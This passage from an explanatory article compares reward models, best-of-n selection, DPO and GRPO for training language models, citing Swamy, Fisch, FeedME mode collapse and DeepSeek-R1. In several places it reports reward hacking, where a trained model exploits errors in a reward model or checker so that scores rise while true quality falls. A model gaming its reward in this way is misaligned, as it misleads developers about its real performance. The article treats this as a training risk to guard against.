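| Reward model | 1,000,000 | 0.78% | 7,800 | 1.65 |

With a stricter threshold, the reward model selects examples as good as the raters' and still supplies over 15 times as many. This depends on the reward model being reasonably good. If its correlation were 0.3, even the highest-scoring sample out of a million would have an expected gain of only about 1.46.

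The calculation also assumes that the correlation is as high among the top-scoring samples as elsewhere, and that it stays high as the model being trained changes. Either assumption could fail, because that model can learn to exploit consistent errors in the reward model. A developer can therefore hold back some of the ratings, for example by using 6,000 to fit the first reward model and 1,000 in each of four later rounds to rate the latest model's highest-scoring samples. The developer can use those later ratings to check whether the reward model is still reliable on high-scoring samples, and to refit it.

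Direct selection is a good choice for a single round when a few hundred excellent examples are enough. It doesn't require training a second network, and a person has approved every example.

### Why fit a reward model if it adds no information?

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the judgements it was fitted to. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this fact to pose a puzzle. If a set of judgements D produces a reward model r, and r produces a trained model π, then

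I(preferences; π) ≤ I(preferences; r) ≤ I(preferences; D),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Each step can lose information and none can create it. Drawing new samples doesn't help, because their scores come from the same reward model. Yet reinforcement learning on a reward model usually beats training directly on the judgements.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes end at the same model if reward models and language models can represent the same set of scores and training finds the exact optimum. Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B 80% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices gives A a reward ln 4 higher than B's. If training then maximises average reward plus entropy, each output's probability becomes proportional to exp(reward), so A gets 80% and B gets 20%. The direct route adjusts the language model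 until its log-probabilities predict the choices, which also gives A 80% and B 20%.

The puzzle concerns a fixed set of judgements. When a program scores new samples against an answer key or a test suite, each scored sample adds information that the training data didn't have. Direct selection uses these scores directly, and fitting a reward model to them would lose information.

### Checking can be easier to learn than writing

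To find out why the longer route works better in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise posts. They compared offline and online training, starting both from the same weights and using the same human comparisons and DPO loss. The offline version trained directly on the comparisons. The online version fitted a reward model to them and drew 25 summaries per prompt from the language model. It then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a pair, which is best-of-25 selection with the worst sample added as a negative example.

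With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version did clearly better. Its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers used smaller fractions of the data. They considered several explanations:

- Fresh samples might be useful in themselves. But the reward model supplied all their scores, so they carried no new human judgements.
- Online training might keep the model closer to its starting point. Both versions used the same form of regularisation, and the lead remained.
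- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier, as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. Nearly tripling the amount of online training data, by adding prompts, barely changed the result.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. When every comparison came from one model's own samples, a round of online training still improved a model that had already been through offline DPO.
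- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar outputs. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which still needed explaining.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking an output can be simpler to learn than writing one. In a maze, for example, a checker only needs to recognise whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that finds the route must choose the right direction at every junction. If training finds a simple reward model first, the second stage only has to search among language models that are optimal for some simple reward model. That set is much smaller than the set of all possible language models, so the same judgements leave fewer candidates.

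One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of n summaries about as well as one of equal size. The researchers also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if checking were no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, which are simple to write, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. They also tested scoring by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary. Checking perfectly would then require having that summary, and a model that had it could copy it, so checking is no easier than writing. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

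Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so its scores may have been inaccurate. The main experiments cover only one task, and GPT-4o, which gave the verdicts, also supplied the preference labels in some of them. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

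They also did not test the filter in the label-budget example, since their offline version learned from pairs and not from a small set of top-rated samples. If they are right, however, a reward model should help most when good outputs are easy for people to recognise but hard for the model being trained to write. They found that a DPO-trained model could improve its results by ranking its own samples with the reward implied by its probabilities, though a separately fitted reward model ranked them considerably better.

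### A failure of training directly on preferences

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, give a different argument for an explicit reward model. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β · Δ), with Δ = log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)],

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), p is the model in training and p₀ is the starting model. The loss depends only on how the two outputs change relative to each other, so it can fall while both become less likely.

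Suppose the preferred and rejected outputs both start with a probability of 1%, and training cuts the preferred one to 0.001% and the rejected one to 10⁻¹². With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, but the model almost never writes the output that people preferred, and the lost probability has gone to outputs that nobody judged. Fisch and colleagues prove that the lowest possible loss allows this kind of result in a simplified setting where no output appears in more than one pair. A larger β can slow the drift but doesn't change the end result.

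Their remedy is to fit a reward model r first, then train the language model to reproduce its reward differences by minimising

[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − β · Δ]².

Because the reward difference is finite, pushing the two outputs' probabilities further apart eventually raises the loss. But the loss still constrains only relative probabilities, so the method needs varied outputs to work as intended. It doesn't need reinforcement learning, since the reward model can score all the training outputs in advance. Fisch and colleagues also propose a cautious version that trains against a family of plausible reward models instead of one.

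They report that their methods performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. The main argument for a reward model is therefore robustness. Some published comparisons may also understate DPO's performance, since Swamy and colleagues got much higher scores than earlier papers had reported after spending a long time tuning it.

Positive-only training doesn't have this flaw, because in the example its loss would rise from 4.6 to 11.5 as the preferred output became rarer. A developer who wants to avoid a reward model can train on the selected samples alone, but the model then learns nothing from the rejected ones.

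### OpenAI's models trained on top-rated samples

OpenAI once sold language models trained partly by direct selection on human ratings, a method its documentation called FeedME. It fine-tuned these models, which included text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. FeedME was therefore closer to learning from a group of related models than to a model training on its own output. OpenAI trained the next version, text-davinci-003, using PPO against a reward model.

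Users noticed that text-davinci-002 had lost variety. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a researcher writing as janus asked it "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1 and got nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer. The model often gave single tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while an older model, davinci, chose fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42.

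Raising the sampling temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense. When janus replaced some words halfway through a reply, the model often returned to the same closing sentence. But text-davinci-002 still gave a fairly even spread when the prompt imitated a Python program choosing a random number.

In the post's original title, janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which janus and many others believed at the time had produced the model. After learning that it hadn't, janus corrected the post. The evidence that training on top-rated samples was the real cause is weak.

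*RLHF Does Not Appear to Differentially Cause Mode Collapse*, a post from the research company Conjecture, compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 with their shared base model. The later model, trained with PPO, didn't collapse to 97. Across four prompts, however, the base model was not consistently the most varied. The post suggests that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, may preserve variety.

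One commenter disagreed because they had found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry. They pointed out that entropy measured one token at a time can miss this, since a model may word a story in many ways and still always end it the same way. Reinforcement learning can also destroy variety. In an anecdote janus reports, OpenAI researchers once over-trained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and almost every text it wrote turned into a wedding party.

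None of these comparisons isolates the training method. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in their data, and davinci, which janus used for comparison, wasn't the base model of text-davinci-002. Some loss of variety is intended, since a user who asks a factual question twice usually wants the same answer. The observations show that a model trained partly on top-rated samples was strikingly repetitive on some prompts, but not that selection caused the repetition or that a reward model would have prevented it.

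### How DeepSeek-R1 combined the methods

In practice, a laboratory can use all three approaches on the same model. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a sequence of stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Train it with GRPO on problems that rules can check, with a bonus for reasoning in a single language.
3. Draw several solutions per prompt from the resulting model, keep the correct ones, and fine-tune the base model on them together with other data.
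4. Run GRPO again, using rules to score reasoning problems and reward models to score general requests.
5. Fine-tune smaller models on the data from stage 3, a step known as distillation.

The selection stage produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. The developers used rules to score some of them, such as mathematical answers in a fixed format. Where no rule would work, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model, to judge whether the solution was correct, given the reference answer. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, which a correctness check would not catch.

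The developers then added about 200,000 samples on topics such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's training data. The full set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, about 4.3 billion in total. Mathematics accounted for 49% of the samples and code for 26%.

Fine-tuning restarted from the base model, as in ReST-EM, so the data had to carry over what the earlier model had learned through reinforcement learning. Creating the data took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero, a separate model trained only with reinforcement learning, and 41,000 for R1 itself. Selection took far less compute, but it depended on a model that compute-intensive reinforcement learning had already improved.

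DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because it had found that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes additional computing. It had no exact check for general requests, so it fitted two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the order randomised, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. They trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

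These precautions didn't prevent overfitting. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The developers used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final GRPO stage's 1,700 steps.

This was one laboratory's recipe in early 2025. It used selection to turn the results of reinforcement learning into clean data that could train other models, a more specific purpose than selection had in FeedME or Llama 2 Chat.

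### When a policy gradient is worth the trouble

A policy gradient needs a score for every sample it trains on. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 samples per step, or about 5.3 million samples. Rating them by hand at three minutes each would take about 266,000 hours. A developer running a policy gradient at that scale therefore needs a program or a reward model to do the scoring.

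When a reliable program can check solutions, positive-only training is a sensible first step. It came close to GRPO's accuracy in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, and a developer can build it from ordinary sampling and fine-tuning software. It also produces a dataset that people can inspect, filter for style and reuse to train another model. A policy gradient becomes worth the extra work when training will run for many rounds and enough prompts have both right and wrong solutions. Lowering the probability of wrong solutions can keep the model improving after gains from positive-only training have slowed.

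The choice also depends on how much the developer trusts the score. Reinforcement learning continuously optimises the model's outputs against a reward model, so it keeps favouring the same errors in the reward model's scores. One round of best-of-n limits how far selection can favour those errors, and the developer can then stop and collect new ratings. A reward model that is too unreliable for thousands of policy-gradient steps may still be good enough to choose among eight samples.

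The table gives a starting point for five common situations.

| Situation | Recommended method | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, cheap check | Filter and fine-tune for a few rounds, then switch to GRPO if progress slows | The program can score every sample, and the simpler method may be enough | The model exploits flaws in the check |
| Costly human judgement | Fit a reward model, select with a small n, and buy some new ratings every round. For one small round, train directly on the top-rated samples | Each rating helps to score many samples | The model learns the reward model's errors |
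| Graded, noisy metric | Best-of-n with a small n, and a different metric to decide when to stop | Only the ranking matters, and n limits the shift in each round | Measured utility rises while true quality falls |
| Rare successes | Give hard prompts more draws, save every success and train on all of them. If there are still none, use easier prompts or a stronger model's solutions | A correct solution stays useful after the model changes, and GRPO learns nothing from a group that is entirely wrong | False accepts outnumber real successes |
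| Need for varied outputs | Filter the base model's samples once, keep several distinct solutions per prompt and limit the number of rounds. For longer training, use a method such as α-DPG | An exact filter keeps the base model's proportions among good outputs | Rare solutions disappear while the training score stays high |
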